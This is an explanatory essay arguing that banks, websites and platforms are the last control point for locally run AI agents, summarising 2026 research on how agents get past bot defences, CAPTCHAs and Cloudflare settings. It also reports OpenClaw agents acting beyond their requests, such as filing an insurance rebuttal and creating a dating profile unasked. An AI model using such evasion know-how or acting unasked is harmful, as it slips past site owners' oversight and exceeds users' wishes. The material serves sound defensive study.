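# Banks, websites and platforms as the last point where an AI agent's actions can be stopped

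## What a locally run agent depends on to act

An AI agent is an AI model in a software loop that takes actions, such as clicking, calling programs or sending messages, to pursue a goal someone gave it. Many people know agents as a product that a company runs on its own servers. That company, the agent's operator, can watch what the agent does, turn down a task, and close the account of a customer who misuses it. But a person can also run both the software and the model at home, because several AI developers publish models for anyone to download. Such an agent has no operator, and no AI company can switch it off.

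A locally run agent still needs other people's computers to get much done. Money moves when a bank changes its ledger, and an email arrives when the recipient's mail provider accepts it. Banks, email providers, social platforms, online shops and APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another company's service) are the agent's counterparty services, meaning services owned by someone else on which the agent's actions take effect. This dependence is the basis for the claim that these services are the last control point for an agent without an operator. A control point is a place where some party can see an agent's action and stop, limit or undo it. If the claim holds, a fair amount of AI safety depends on bank fraud teams and website administrators.

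### The parts of an agent, and where they run

An agent consists of a model, a loop, tools and credentials. The model only takes in text and produces text. The loop is an ordinary program that sends the model the user's message, the earlier conversation and some standing instructions. The model returns either a reply for the user or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, such as one that runs a command, opens a page or sends a message. The loop runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, repeating this until the model returns a reply and no more requests. Credentials are the passwords, keys, card numbers and saved logins that make an outside service treat the agent's request as its user's own.

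OpenClaw is the best-known software of this kind. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under another name. It is free and open source, and its users mostly talk to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to the United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, the program runs on the user's machine and connects the messaging apps, the tools and an external language model. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides a run into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence, which is the cycle above plus saving the transcript at the end.

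A locally run agent keeps its loop, tools and credentials on the user's own machine, but the model usually runs in a data centre. freeCodeCamp's beginner tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists an API key from the AI company Anthropic as a prerequisite, along with a phone and a machine that stays on. An agent set up this way sends every prompt to Anthropic, which can refuse to answer.

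Anthropic showed the extent of that power in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that the company stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate plans with outside agent software, starting with OpenClaw, and that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher. In May, Anthropic allowed this use again but limited it to a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic acted because of computing costs and had no complaint about what the agents were doing, but a company with this power can also cut off a single dangerous agent.

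Once the user connects the agent to a model on the same machine, no model provider can cut it off. OpenClaw's guide *Local models* warns that "local models skip provider-side filters". No outside company logs the prompts or has a user account it could close. The model may still refuse certain requests if its maker trained it to, but the user can retrain it or download one that refuses less.

The owner can also add checks, such as an OpenClaw plugin that inspects each tool call before it runs and can block it. This helps against prompt injection, where someone plants text in a web page or message and the model treats it as an instruction. It does not stop an owner who means harm, because the owner can delete the plugin.

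An internet provider can cut the agent's connection, but most of the traffic is encrypted, so the provider cannot single out one action to block. If the owner runs the model on a rented server, the hosting company can shut the server down, but it would ordinarily see little more than that the customer's graphics cards are busy. By contrast, the bank, website or platform the agent is using receives the action in a form it can read.

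### How good the downloadable models are

This matters mainly if a model on a private machine can run an agent properly, which until recently was reasonable to doubt. An "open-weight" model is one whose developers publish its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps for comparisons over time, and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score.

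On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so open-weight models probably lag further behind the best models in existence than behind the best ones on sale.

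Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a measure closer to what agents do, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model can complete in half of its attempts, and gets about 4.4 months. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with published or promised weights had ever scored so well against the frontier. A downloaded model will therefore probably be able to do by the summer whatever a hosted agent can do on a website this winter, and nobody will be able to withdraw the model.

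The weights are free, but the hardware to run them can be expensive. OpenClaw recommends at least two fully equipped Mac Studio computers or an equivalent set of graphics cards, at $30,000 or more, to run an agent comfortably. It says a single card with 24 gigabytes of memory can handle lighter work, but slowly. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* suggests a model with 27 billion parameters for a card of that size, and models with 9 or 12 billion for cheaper cards. These models are much smaller than those in Raschka's comparison. OpenClaw's developers also warn that small or heavily compressed models raise the risk of prompt injection, and they advise keeping a hosted model configured as a fallback.

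At the end of 2026, a small firm, a keen hobbyist or a criminal group can therefore afford a strong agent with no operator, but most households can't. Plenty of people who say they run a "local agent" still rely on a model provider, which can cut them off. So the claim that banks, websites and platforms are the last point where an agent can be stopped applies only to agents that run without a provider.

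### One task, from request to itinerary

Suppose a woman in Leeds runs an AI agent entirely on her own hardware at home. She tells it to find the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday, pay for it with her card, and email the itinerary to her brother.

If she sends the instruction over WhatsApp, it passes through WhatsApp's servers, and WhatsApp could close her account. The model then works out a plan, and the loop saves the transcript, including the plan, on her disk. If she typed the instruction at her own keyboard instead, she owns every machine used so far, and no outsider has seen anything.

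Next the agent opens a flight-comparison site. The server belongs to the site's owner, who can answer the request, answer it slowly, require the visitor to pass a test, or refuse it. The server records the request only as a line in a log. A refusal from this site barely hinders the agent, because it can use other comparison sites or the airlines' own pages.

To book a flight, the agent enters the user's name and passport number on the airline's site. The airline's reservation system, run by the airline or a contractor, then takes a seat off sale and stores the booking. Travel sites that resell the airline's seats must get them from the same inventory. If the airline refuses to record the booking, even a very capable agent can't get the user a seat on its flights.

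The payment involves more companies. The airline's payment processor asks, through the card network, whether the bank that issued the card will approve the charge. The bank's ledger is the record that counts. The processor, the network and the bank can each decline, and the bank may ask her to confirm in its app before it approves the charge. Payment is also the step with the most established ways to undo an action afterwards, since the airline can refund the fare and the bank can take up a disputed charge.

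The last step is sending the email. Her mail provider checks her login, saves a copy in her sent mail and passes the message to her brother's provider, which puts it in his inbox or spam folder, or rejects it. She could do without her own provider by running a mail server at home, but the email would still have to go through her brother's.

Only the planning was hidden from everyone else. The steps that mattered took place on machines belonging to an airline, a bank and a mail company. OpenClaw's *Multi-profile and existing-session attach* describes a mode in which the agent works inside the Chrome browser the user already has open, with her tabs and logins. She has to switch on a debugging setting and approve the connection, and the developers rate this mode as riskier than giving the agent a separate browser because the agent acts inside her signed-in session. To the airline, this looks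 like a known customer using her usual browser from her usual address, so it could refuse her but has no obvious reason to.

### The argument in three premises

Put generally, the case for counterparty services as the last control point goes like this:

1. Most consequential actions change a record on a machine that someone else owns.
2. That owner can refuse to make the change.
3. The owner can tell which requests to refuse.

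The idea is older than the current generation of agents. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) wrote about misuse of language models generally, using phishing as their main example. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model writing the text has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They concluded that "defenses against misuse must primarily be located outside models", at "the downstream sites where attackers use the outputs of AI models". For phishing, that means the email scanners and lists of bad links that mail companies have been improving for a couple of decades.

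Narayanan and Kapoor accepted, as an exception, that models should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, whatever the context. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe objected to the blanket form of their thesis and held that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model. He has a point about hosted models and about what a developer does before releasing anything. The dispute matters much less for a model already on somebody's disk, because outsiders can no longer enforce measures there. Narayanan and Kapoor also credited closed models with one real safety advantage, because the company can monitor queries, spot malicious use afterwards and suspend the account. A fully local agent removes that advantage, so downstream defences have to do more.

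*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents. Much research tries to make agents safe by changing the agents themselves, for instance by training them to follow instructions. Chan and colleagues compare this to driver training and propose the equivalent of traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. These are systems outside the agent that tie it to a legal person, give agent traffic separate channels, or roll back what an agent did. They reason that "restricting an agent's interactions correspondingly restricts the agent's potential negative impacts", which roughly combines the first two premises. They present these systems as a complement to work on the agent itself. Calling counterparty services the *last* control point is a stronger claim, and a fully local agent lacks the safeguards within the agent that these systems are meant to complement.

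The first premise seems to hold for everyday tasks. The United Nations University collected stories of what OpenClaw agents had done for their users. One negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email, another filed a rebuttal to an insurer's denial without being asked, and a third set up a dating profile on its own initiative. These actions depended on a mail provider, an insurer and a dating site accepting what the agents submitted. The evidence against the premise comes from actions taken without the consent of a system's owner, most clearly breaking into a computer.

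On the second premise, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, find that existing law, contracts and practice leave platforms "practically unlimited discretion to block agent access". They object to this, arguing that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent instead, and that a platform should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm. If legislators or courts adopted this view, platforms would have less power to refuse agents. Lawsuits such as Amazon's against the AI company Perplexity also bear on this premise, as do commercial incentives, since a shop that turns away agents may be turning away customers.

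The third premise is probably the weakest. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, has a commercial interest in saying that it can tell visitors apart. Yet its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) concedes that a server can see a request but not who or what is behind it, and that an assistant booking concert tickets is not meaningfully different from a person booking them by hand. Pattison and colleagues likewise argue that websites are less able to distinguish agents from people because agents can use ordinary browsers competently. The direct evidence comes from tests of agents in real browsers against the defences websites use. Some have proposed that agents sign their requests with a cryptographic key, which would help websites recognise agents, but only those whose owners want to be recognised.

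However, an owner doesn't always need to tell agents from people to stop harm. The airline in the Lisbon example cannot easily see that an agent made the booking, but the booking did no harm. Had the agent used a stolen card, the bank would have looked for signs of theft whether a person or a program typed the number. In Cloudflare's words, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." The email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend likewise check the link and the attachment, not the author. Some controls need even less information. A mail provider that caps how many messages any account may send in a day slows down spammers and runaway agents without recognising either, though the cap sometimes stops a legitimate sender, such as a choir secretary with a long mailing list.

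## How websites identify and block automated visitors

Websites were trying to tell programs from people long before language models, because spammers, ticket resellers and scrapers (programs that copy a site's contents) automated their visits. Bot management software decides whether to admit, challenge, slow or block an automated visitor. Most of it compares each visitor with a person using an ordinary browser, rather than looking for AI specifically. An agent working in its user's own browser resembles such a person in most respects.

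In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) recorded how agents appear to web servers. In January and February 2026 they sent twelve tools to their own decoy websites, including simple download programs and six AI agents, one of which was OpenClaw. They also visited the same sites by hand for comparison. OpenClaw used a hosted model, but its browser ran on the researchers' laptops. A website interacts only with the browser, so where the model runs makes no difference to the site.

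### The checks on one request

Suppose the agent in Leeds opens the airline's site in its owner's Chrome. The site can check information as it arrives, starting with the internet address. Commercial databases record which network an address belongs to, whether that network is a broadband provider or a data centre, and whether anyone has reported abuse from that address. Few people browse from data centres, so a program on a rented server is suspect from the start.

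In the decoy tests, 88% of the addresses used by ChatGPT's hosted agent were classified as data-centre addresses. Two other hosted agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, each connected through more than thirty networks and almost never looked like data-centre traffic, because their makers route them through home connections in the United States. The agents on the researchers' own laptops came from a single network and were not flagged. The Leeds agent likewise uses its owner's home broadband, so an airline that blocked that address would also block her and anyone else in the house.

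Next, the browser and server agree on encryption in an exchange called the TLS handshake. The browser starts by sending an unencrypted message that lists the protocol versions, ciphers and extensions it supports. Different programs build this list differently, so a service can use it as a fingerprint to recognise the type of client without being told. JA4, a widely used fingerprinting method, condenses the message into a short code containing a few readable facts, such as the protocol version and number of ciphers, followed by hashes (short checksums) of the lists. If a visitor claims to be Chrome but its handshake matches a Python library's, the server can infer that the claim is false.

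JA4 identifies the program that makes a connection, not who is operating it. Chrome produced three JA4 codes when the researchers browsed by hand, and two of the same three when OpenClaw controlled it. OpenClaw also fetched some pages with a Python script instead of the browser, and those requests always produced a code that cURL, a command-line download tool, produced as well. The same agent can therefore look like a customer on one request and an obvious script on the next, depending on which tool the model picks.

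Fayolle and colleagues put a number on how telling such a trait is. They take the share of a tool's connections that show a given value and multiply it by one minus the share of all other tools' connections that show it:

V-score = P(value | this tool) × (1 − P(value | any other tool))

Scrapy, a scraping program, had a JA4 code that appeared in all of its connections and no others, giving it the maximum score of 1. OpenClaw's most common code in Chrome appeared in 59% of its connections and scored 0.52, which implies that about 12% of the other connections had it too. The comparison pool consisted mostly of other automated tools. The score would be lower on an airline's site, because a large share of the airline's customers use Chrome and the code would be far more common among them than it was in the pool.

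Once the connection is encrypted, the browser sends its request with a set of headers, short labelled lines that give, among other things, the browser's name and version (the "User-Agent"), the languages the user reads, and any cookies the site stored earlier. Crawlers run by the large AI companies generally give their own names in the User-Agent line, so a server can block them by name. But any client can put any text there, so a careful site compares the line with the address and the handshake. The Leeds agent's headers pass this check because Chrome wrote them. They also include the cookie that shows the agent's owner is logged in. An agent that signs its requests would also put the signature in the headers.

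Once the page loads, its scripts can collect the browser's screen resolution, installed fonts, plugins and exact software versions, which together come close to identifying a single device. Advertisers use this combination, called a browser fingerprint, to track people. Websites trying to detect bots check it for contradictions, such as fonts that don't belong with the operating system the browser reports, or the absence of plugins that nearly everyone has.

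When an agent runs in a separate browser, a website sees the hardware of an ordinary home computer. When it is attached to its owner's browser, the site also sees the owner's fonts, screen and plugins. Fayolle and colleagues distinguished all six agents from human visits by combining the address, handshake, header and browser layers, but all the human visits came from two laptops running the same operating system. Telling agents from people is much harder for a site with a million customers on every kind of device.

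Any of these checks can lead to a challenge, a test that a visitor must pass before the site serves the page. The visible kind is the CAPTCHA, which asks the visitor to read distorted letters or pick out pictures of traffic lights. Newer versions show only a tick-box or run silently, relying on the browser fingerprint and the visitor's behaviour. Proof-of-work challenges make the browser do a calculation. The open-source program Anubis, for example, has it compute SHA-256 checksums. This delays a single visitor only briefly, but someone fetching millions of pages has to pay for a lot of computing. Proof of work therefore deters mass scraping but does almost nothing to stop an agent from booking one flight.

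A challenge mainly tests whether a working browser is present and, in the visible versions, whether the visitor can recognise a picture and click on it. That worked reasonably well against scripts, which fail on puzzles their author did not foresee. A local agent has a real browser and a model that can read the screen, and OpenClaw got through every challenge in the decoy tests. Cloudflare also gives a visitor who passes a challenge a cookie that lets the browser skip it for a while, so an agent attached to its user's browser may benefit from a challenge the user passed a few minutes earlier.

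The last layer is behaviour on the page, such as how visitors move the cursor, scroll and type, and the order in which they open pages. Google's reCAPTCHA analyses cursor movements along with cookies, device history and browsing behaviour, according to Fayolle and colleagues. An agent probably differs from its owner more in this layer than in any other, since it may fill in a passenger form all at once and then pause while the model works out the next step. But people also pause, and some use password managers that fill in forms all at once. Fayolle and colleagues deliberately left this layer out because observing it takes repeated interactions, so their data don't show how much it would add. Behavioural checks also work only after the site has let the visitor in. That is too late to stop someone copying a page, but an airline can still use them because it can withhold the booking until the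 end.

### Files that ask and servers that refuse

Much of what websites publish about bots is a request. The oldest form is robots.txt, which dates from 1994. It is a plain text file, kept at a fixed place on a site, that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site they should stay out of. A crawler's maker decides whether it reads the file at all. One of the decoy sites was protected only by a robots.txt file, which stopped one of the twelve tools, Scrapy. Scrapy obeys such files unless its user changes a setting. cURL and another download program, wget, never requested the file.

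Voluntary rules can still work well. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that the big search engines have consistently followed robots.txt, and attribute this to incentives. Search engines need websites' goodwill, but scrapers that want as much data as possible don't, and often ignore the file.

A proposed file called agent-permissions.json would let websites set rules for what AI agents may do on a page, whereas robots.txt only covers which pages a crawler may fetch. One part holds rules for particular buttons and links. A site could let agents press "Post" at most ten times an hour, require a person's confirmation before an agent follows a link, or put some buttons off limits. A second part holds instructions in ordinary language, for example that an agent opening an account must add "_bot" to its username, or must not send direct messages to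 anyone except the site's administrators. A third lists APIs that the agent could use instead of the web page.

Their example of a travel assistant closely matches the Lisbon booking. The airline could allow an agent to check seats and flight times but forbid it to confirm or pay without a human's approval. Many owners would be happy for their agents to follow such a rule. Sites currently have no standard way to state one, so those that worry about agents tend to block everything that looks automated. With the file in place, a site's firewall could check whether a visitor is following the rules instead of whether it is an agent.

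The firewall could check some rules more easily than others. A server can count posts per hour without the agent's help, but it cannot tell whether the woman in Leeds approved the payment or the agent clicked the button on its own. Marro and colleagues accept that rule-breaking agents will remain a problem and want sites to focus on blocking them. They also concede that sites that depend on advertising may not want the bargain. A fully local agent whose owner means harm would ignore the file.

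A server can block a visitor without its cooperation by returning an error, usually "403 Forbidden", or by dropping the connection. This only works if the server recognizes which visitors to refuse. If it identifies them by the name they give or by their IP address, a visitor can get through by changing that name or address.

A site's robots.txt file often contradicts its firewall settings. In *Say it once*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Jin-Hee Lee describes site owners whose robots.txt disallows a crawler that their firewall lets in, and reports that some crawlers treat the mismatch as a reason to ignore the file or try to get around the firewall. In August 2026 Cloudflare therefore announced Bot Preference Sync, a feature that writes a site's robots.txt from the blocking settings its owner has already chosen.

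### Cloudflare and the other vendors

Few website owners run these checks themselves. An owner who uses Cloudflare changes the domain's address records so that visitors connect to Cloudflare's servers first. Cloudflare completes the TLS handshake, reads the headers, applies the rules the owner has picked on a settings page, and passes on the requests those rules allow. According to figures from the survey firm W3Techs, cited by Fayolle and colleagues, 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. One company therefore handles blocking for more than a fifth of websites, though each owner decides whom to block. When Cloudflare learns to recognise a new kind of visitor, it can offer the block to all of those owners at once.

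Bot Fight Mode is one of the two Cloudflare tools that matter most for small sites. It is free, and when it flags traffic as suspicious, it sends the browser a script that takes a lot of computation to run. In the decoy tests it let through even cURL, which is named in its own request headers. After checking their logs, Fayolle and colleagues concluded that Bot Fight Mode acts only on traffic from known data centres, whereas theirs came from a university. If this inference from one network is right, the tool would do little to stop an agent on home broadband.

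Turnstile is Cloudflare's replacement for the CAPTCHA, and a website owner can put it in front of a particular step, such as a login form. It estimates whether a visitor is human by checking in the background how the browser behaves, how it runs scripts and what device it is on. Because it examines the browser itself, it can catch automated visitors that come from an IP address with a good reputation, which Bot Fight Mode apparently doesn't do. Another Cloudflare product, AI Labyrinth, doesn't block the visitors it has identified as bots but leads them into AI-generated decoy pages that waste their time and computing power.

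Google's reCAPTCHA v3 does much the same job as Turnstile but relies more on the visitor's past, including cookies and device history. It produces a score, and the site sets the threshold below which it acts. An agent in a fresh browser has no history, while one that uses its user's everyday browser may have years of it. Checking history therefore favours the agents that are hardest to recognise by other means.

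Prosopo's CAPTCHA and Anubis are open source, and website owners can install them without routing traffic through another company. Prosopo presents a puzzle to visitors it flags as suspicious, and in the decoy tests most agents that received the puzzle failed it. Anubis checks the User-Agent line before giving the visitor's browser a calculation to complete, and its documentation recommends combining this proof of work with stronger methods such as fingerprinting.

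### Search, Agent and Training

Until 2026 Cloudflare's main control over AI traffic was a single "Block AI bots" switch, which dealt with crawlers that collect training data. Cloudflare replaced it with three categories based on what a visitor does, described in *Your site, your rules* (1 July 2026). Search means collecting or indexing pages to answer questions about them later. Training means taking content to train or fine-tune a model. Agent means automated activity on a person's behalf, usually in real time, such as Gemini or Claude driving Chrome. According to the post, an agent visits to complete a task, often while a person waits.

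Cloudflare lets site owners on every plan, including the free one, set each of the three AI categories separately. Its full list of behaviours also includes "Transact", which covers checkout actions on behalf of users, but the controls that every customer gets leave it out. A shop on a free plan therefore can't use these controls to let agents browse but block them at checkout.

The starting settings changed between the announcement and the launch. In July Cloudflare said that from 15 September every new site would block Training and Agent visitors on pages with advertisements. In August Lee announced a split: owners who tick a box to say that they earn money from advertising get a stricter starting point, and other new sites start with no blocks at all. Harper (2026), in *Cloudflare Just Gave AI Training Bots the Middle Finger*, describes the recommended settings for new ad-supported sites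 as they stood the day after the launch. Put together, the arrangement looks like this:

| Category | New site that earns from ads | Other new site |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Allow | Allow |
| Agent | Block on pages with ads | Allow |
| Training | Disallow | Allow |

Some sources still describe Cloudflare's older plan. Lacsina, in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, reported the July version as taking effect on 15 September, and Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots* gave the same defaults. In late September, Rijo (2026) noticed in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that the documentation and the newer announcement described different outcomes for the same sites, and treated the announcement as current.

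Cloudflare's "Disallow" setting for Training blocks crawlers that only collect training data, such as those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, and a site that blocked it would disappear from their search results. So Cloudflare lets those three in and adds a no-training request to robots.txt, a request that Rijo says Microsoft aims to support only from early 2027. In return, according to Lee, the companies have to meet conditions that include showing site owners which of their pages were available for training. Even with a firewall, a site that needs the search traffic has to rely on these companies to honor the request.

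For the Lisbon trip, the flight-comparison site probably carries advertisements. If it is a new Cloudflare customer on the recommended settings, it blocks Agent visitors on the pages that show them. The airline sells tickets and may show no advertisements, so if it were a new customer, it would not initially block agents.

### Whether the Agent setting covers an agent that doesn't identify itself

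A local agent booking a flight fits Cloudflare's definition because it is automated activity on a person's behalf, and Cloudflare's example of Claude driving Chrome describes almost the same arrangement. The blocking setting also covers some visitors that don't declare themselves. According to Cloudflare's documentation, each option blocks "Verified" bots of that category "plus additional unverified bots that fall under these classifications".

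In practice, how a site treats a bot depends on whether the bot is recognised. Cloudflare labels a bot Verified when its operator has shown that the bot represents itself honestly and doesn't abuse its access. Since July the label alone no longer gets a bot in, and admission depends on the site's setting for that category of bot. The scheme suits a company with a named crawler or a hosted agent. The woman in Leeds has no bot to register, and robots.txt can't list her agent because it has no name of its own.

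Cloudflare finds some unverified bots by keeping lists of User-Agent strings and internet addresses, including those of bots that don't identify themselves, as Fayolle and colleagues describe for the older "Block AI bots" switch. These lists can catch a company that sends undeclared crawlers from its own servers, but they can hardly catch a private person's agent, because it uses Chrome's User-Agent string and a broadband customer's address.

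Cloudflare could also recognise the agent by its browser fingerprint or behaviour. It would then treat the agent as an unverified bot, and Cloudflare says in its July post that it still blocks those by default. If Cloudflare doesn't recognise the agent, it treats it as a person, and the Agent setting doesn't apply. Cloudflare seems aware of this gap. It acknowledges in the same post that, as bot traffic blends with human traffic, its system of trust may not reach beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and adds that small sources of traffic need privacy.

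Cloudflare's Agent setting works well against hosted agents that identify themselves, but it works against local agents only when something else reveals them. The documentation doesn't specify which unverified bots the setting includes or how Cloudflare detects them, so a site owner who blocks the category can't tell how many local agents still get in.

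## How well blocking works against agents in a user's own browser

Site owners can't count the agents that get in unnoticed, but researchers can if they build the site themselves and send it visitors of known types. Three groups did this in 2026. Fayolle and colleagues recorded which defences stopped which tools on their decoy sites, then tried to tell the visitors apart with a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq, 2026) and *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on classifiers.

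The agents in these studies are now old. Fayolle and colleagues ran theirs in January and February 2026, Kang and colleagues opened their test site in mid-April, and Wang and colleagues published in May. The newest model Kang and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5, and their Claude and Gemini releases are dated autumn 2025. Today's agents are probably better at puzzles. It is less clear whether they are also harder to recognise, because that depends at least as much on the browser and the software driving it as on the model.

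### Which tools got past the defences

Fayolle and colleagues put up ten nearly identical sites. One had no protection, and each of the other nine sat behind a single defence or a bundle of them. Over 1,449 visits, mostly automated, they sent in their twelve tools and, for comparison, made 40 visits by hand. An agent had to load the page, write a short post and report an identifier that the page generated. Counting each tool in its most successful configuration, the protected sites let in the following:

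| Visitor | Where its browser ran | Protected sites entered, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Laptop | 9 |
| OpenClaw | Laptop | 9 |
| Claude for Chrome | Laptop | 9 |
| Browser Use | Laptop or cloud | 7 |
| ChatGPT's agent | Cloud | 7 |
| Skyvern | Cloud | 6 |
| Crawl4AI | Laptop | 6 |
| Selenium, Playwright, Puppeteer (browser scripting tools) | Laptop | 5 |
| cURL, wget | Laptop | 3 |
| Scrapy | Laptop | 1 |

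OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, an extension from Anthropic, were the only tools that got in everywhere. Both worked inside an ordinary Chrome browser on a laptop, and no cloud agent matched them. Browser Use and Crawl4AI ran on the same laptops but did worse, so running locally was not enough.

Several of the agents' failures look like clumsiness. Browser Use found the right element in Prosopo's puzzle but failed to click it. Claude for Chrome solved the same puzzle with one Anthropic model and missed the click with another. ChatGPT's agent solved it but got stuck at Turnstile, which kept verifying and never finished. Defences that rely on missed clicks will stop working as models improve.

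Some of the recorded blocks were refusals by the AI model. Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo puzzle in 20 attempts, and OpenClaw, also running a Claude model, declined once. The models cited safety rules against bypassing checks that a visitor is human. Fayolle and colleagues counted these refusals as blocks, which is fair from the site operator's point of view, but the owner of a fully local agent can pick a model that doesn't refuse.

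Products marketed as hiding an agent did not reliably help. Browser Use's cloud agent, running the same model, entered seven of the nine protected sites in normal mode and four in stealth mode. Giving agents explicit permission to use any means didn't raise the overall success rate either. The most successful agents were the ones that already most resembled a customer.

Combining defences stopped more tools. A site with a robots.txt file, a filter on visitors' declared names, the Anubis calculation and the Prosopo puzzle let in only OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT's agent. The equivalent combination built on Cloudflare's free products let in at least one version of every agent except ChatGPT's. Fayolle and colleagues warn that adding more puzzles may also make a site much worse for the people it is meant for.

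Wang and colleagues got a similar result with different agents, five of them local (the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use, Claude, Perplexity's Comet browser and Skyvern) and two in the cloud (ChatGPT's agent and Manus). They put their test site behind Cloudflare's free bot controls, switched on the two for AI visitors, and told each agent to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Cloudflare fully blocked Manus, but the other six agents finished all three tasks.

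The one success is weak evidence that blocking works. Cloudflare's directory lists Manus as a verified bot, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. The logs show that Cloudflare also blocked some requests connected with Claude and Comet, but these came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's own servers, and the browsers on the test machines continued unaffected. A site owner who saw the blocked AI requests on the dashboard might well have concluded that the controls were working.

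This was Cloudflare's free tier, with the settings available before the company introduced its three categories in July. Neither team tested the paid bot management that an airline would be more likely to buy. So there is good evidence that small sites can't keep these agents out, but little evidence about whether large ones can.

Far fewer sites may block automated browsers than load scripts that can detect them. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) distinguishes between loading such a script and acting on its results, which earlier surveys conflated. An earlier scan of the million most popular sites found detection scripts on 127,799 of them, about one in eight. Kang and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement that found active blocking on 2% of the top 10,000 sites.

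### What a trained classifier can recognise

The agents that got past the defences left traces that could be used to identify them afterwards. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the recorded visits and tested whether it could identify the tool or human behind each of the rest. They left out the simplest download programs, which are easy to spot. The classifier was right 60% of the time using only the visitor's internet address and network, 45% using only the encryption handshake, and 81% using both. It reached 93% using the browser's own characteristics and 99.3% using everything combined.

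Those steps matter more for local agents than for cloud agents. The address and the handshake were enough to identify every cloud agent without error, and the handshake alone was enough for ChatGPT's agent. But the classifier kept confusing the local agents until it could also use what the browser reveals, most of it after the page has loaded. In practice, a site can block a recognisable cloud agent before serving it a page, but it has to serve a page to a local agent before it can classify it with much confidence.

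Wang and colleagues ran each of their seven agents 1,000 times and recruited 56 undergraduates to do the same three tasks. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of visits assigned to a category that belong there, and recall (R), the share of visits in that category that the classifier finds.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The classifier scored 0.82 using browser characteristics alone and 0.9994 using behaviour on the page, where 1 is a perfect score. The agents behaved very differently from people. For example, none of the seven moved the pointer across the page in a continuous path, as a person does.

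The browser score seems to contradict the 93% accuracy in the other study, but the errors came mainly from three agents, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which could produce identical browser characteristics when they ran on the same machine. No agent matched a human, but the humans had used their own computers, and Wang and colleagues say the lack of overlap in their data doesn't show that it wouldn't occur in practice. Considerable overlap seems certain when an agent is attached to its owner's everyday browser, which leaves behaviour as the main difference between the woman in Leeds and her agent.

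Behaviour is also a flawed signal because it depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the behavioural classifier on shopping and forum visits and then tested it on flight bookings, its score fell from 0.9994 to 0.63. Adding the browser characteristics raised it to 0.97. An airline using this method would do best to train the classifier on its own booking pages. The airline would also have to wait, because the combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best score and the behavioural one needed about three.

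Kang and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify which agent was visiting a site, as well as whether the visitor was an agent. They sent six agent systems (AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's Operator and Skyvern) through seven small interactive pages, 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. With all kinds of evidence combined, and the crawlers left out, the classifier attributed 97% of visits correctly. It made about six errors in 210, all of which mistook one agent for another. The timing of requests alone gave 100%. After only three requests from a visitor, however, the combined score was a little over 60%, and timing was almost useless because there was so little to measure.

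Surprisingly, timing alone worked better than timing combined with all the other features, probably because the experiment was small. The researchers extracted 181 features from some 210 visits, and with so many features and so few examples, a classifier easily learns chance patterns. They also warn that pacing may change with the task, the network and the model. A downloaded model running on a home graphics card would presumably act at a different pace from a hosted one, and all three teams ran their agents on hosted models.

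The study's comparison also made the classifier's task easier than it would be on a real site. Four of the six agent systems mostly or always sent headers naming "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window, so a site could have blocked them by checking one line of text. The human participants used the researchers' laptop, to keep their own addresses out of the logs. The study is good evidence that agent systems differ from each other, but weaker evidence about an agent that shares a browser with its owner.

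### Why the products miss what the classifiers catch

In studies by Fayolle and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, off-the-shelf defences admitted most of the agents, but classifiers that the researchers trained on the same visits could identify nearly all of them. The agents therefore leave detectable traces that the products do not act on.

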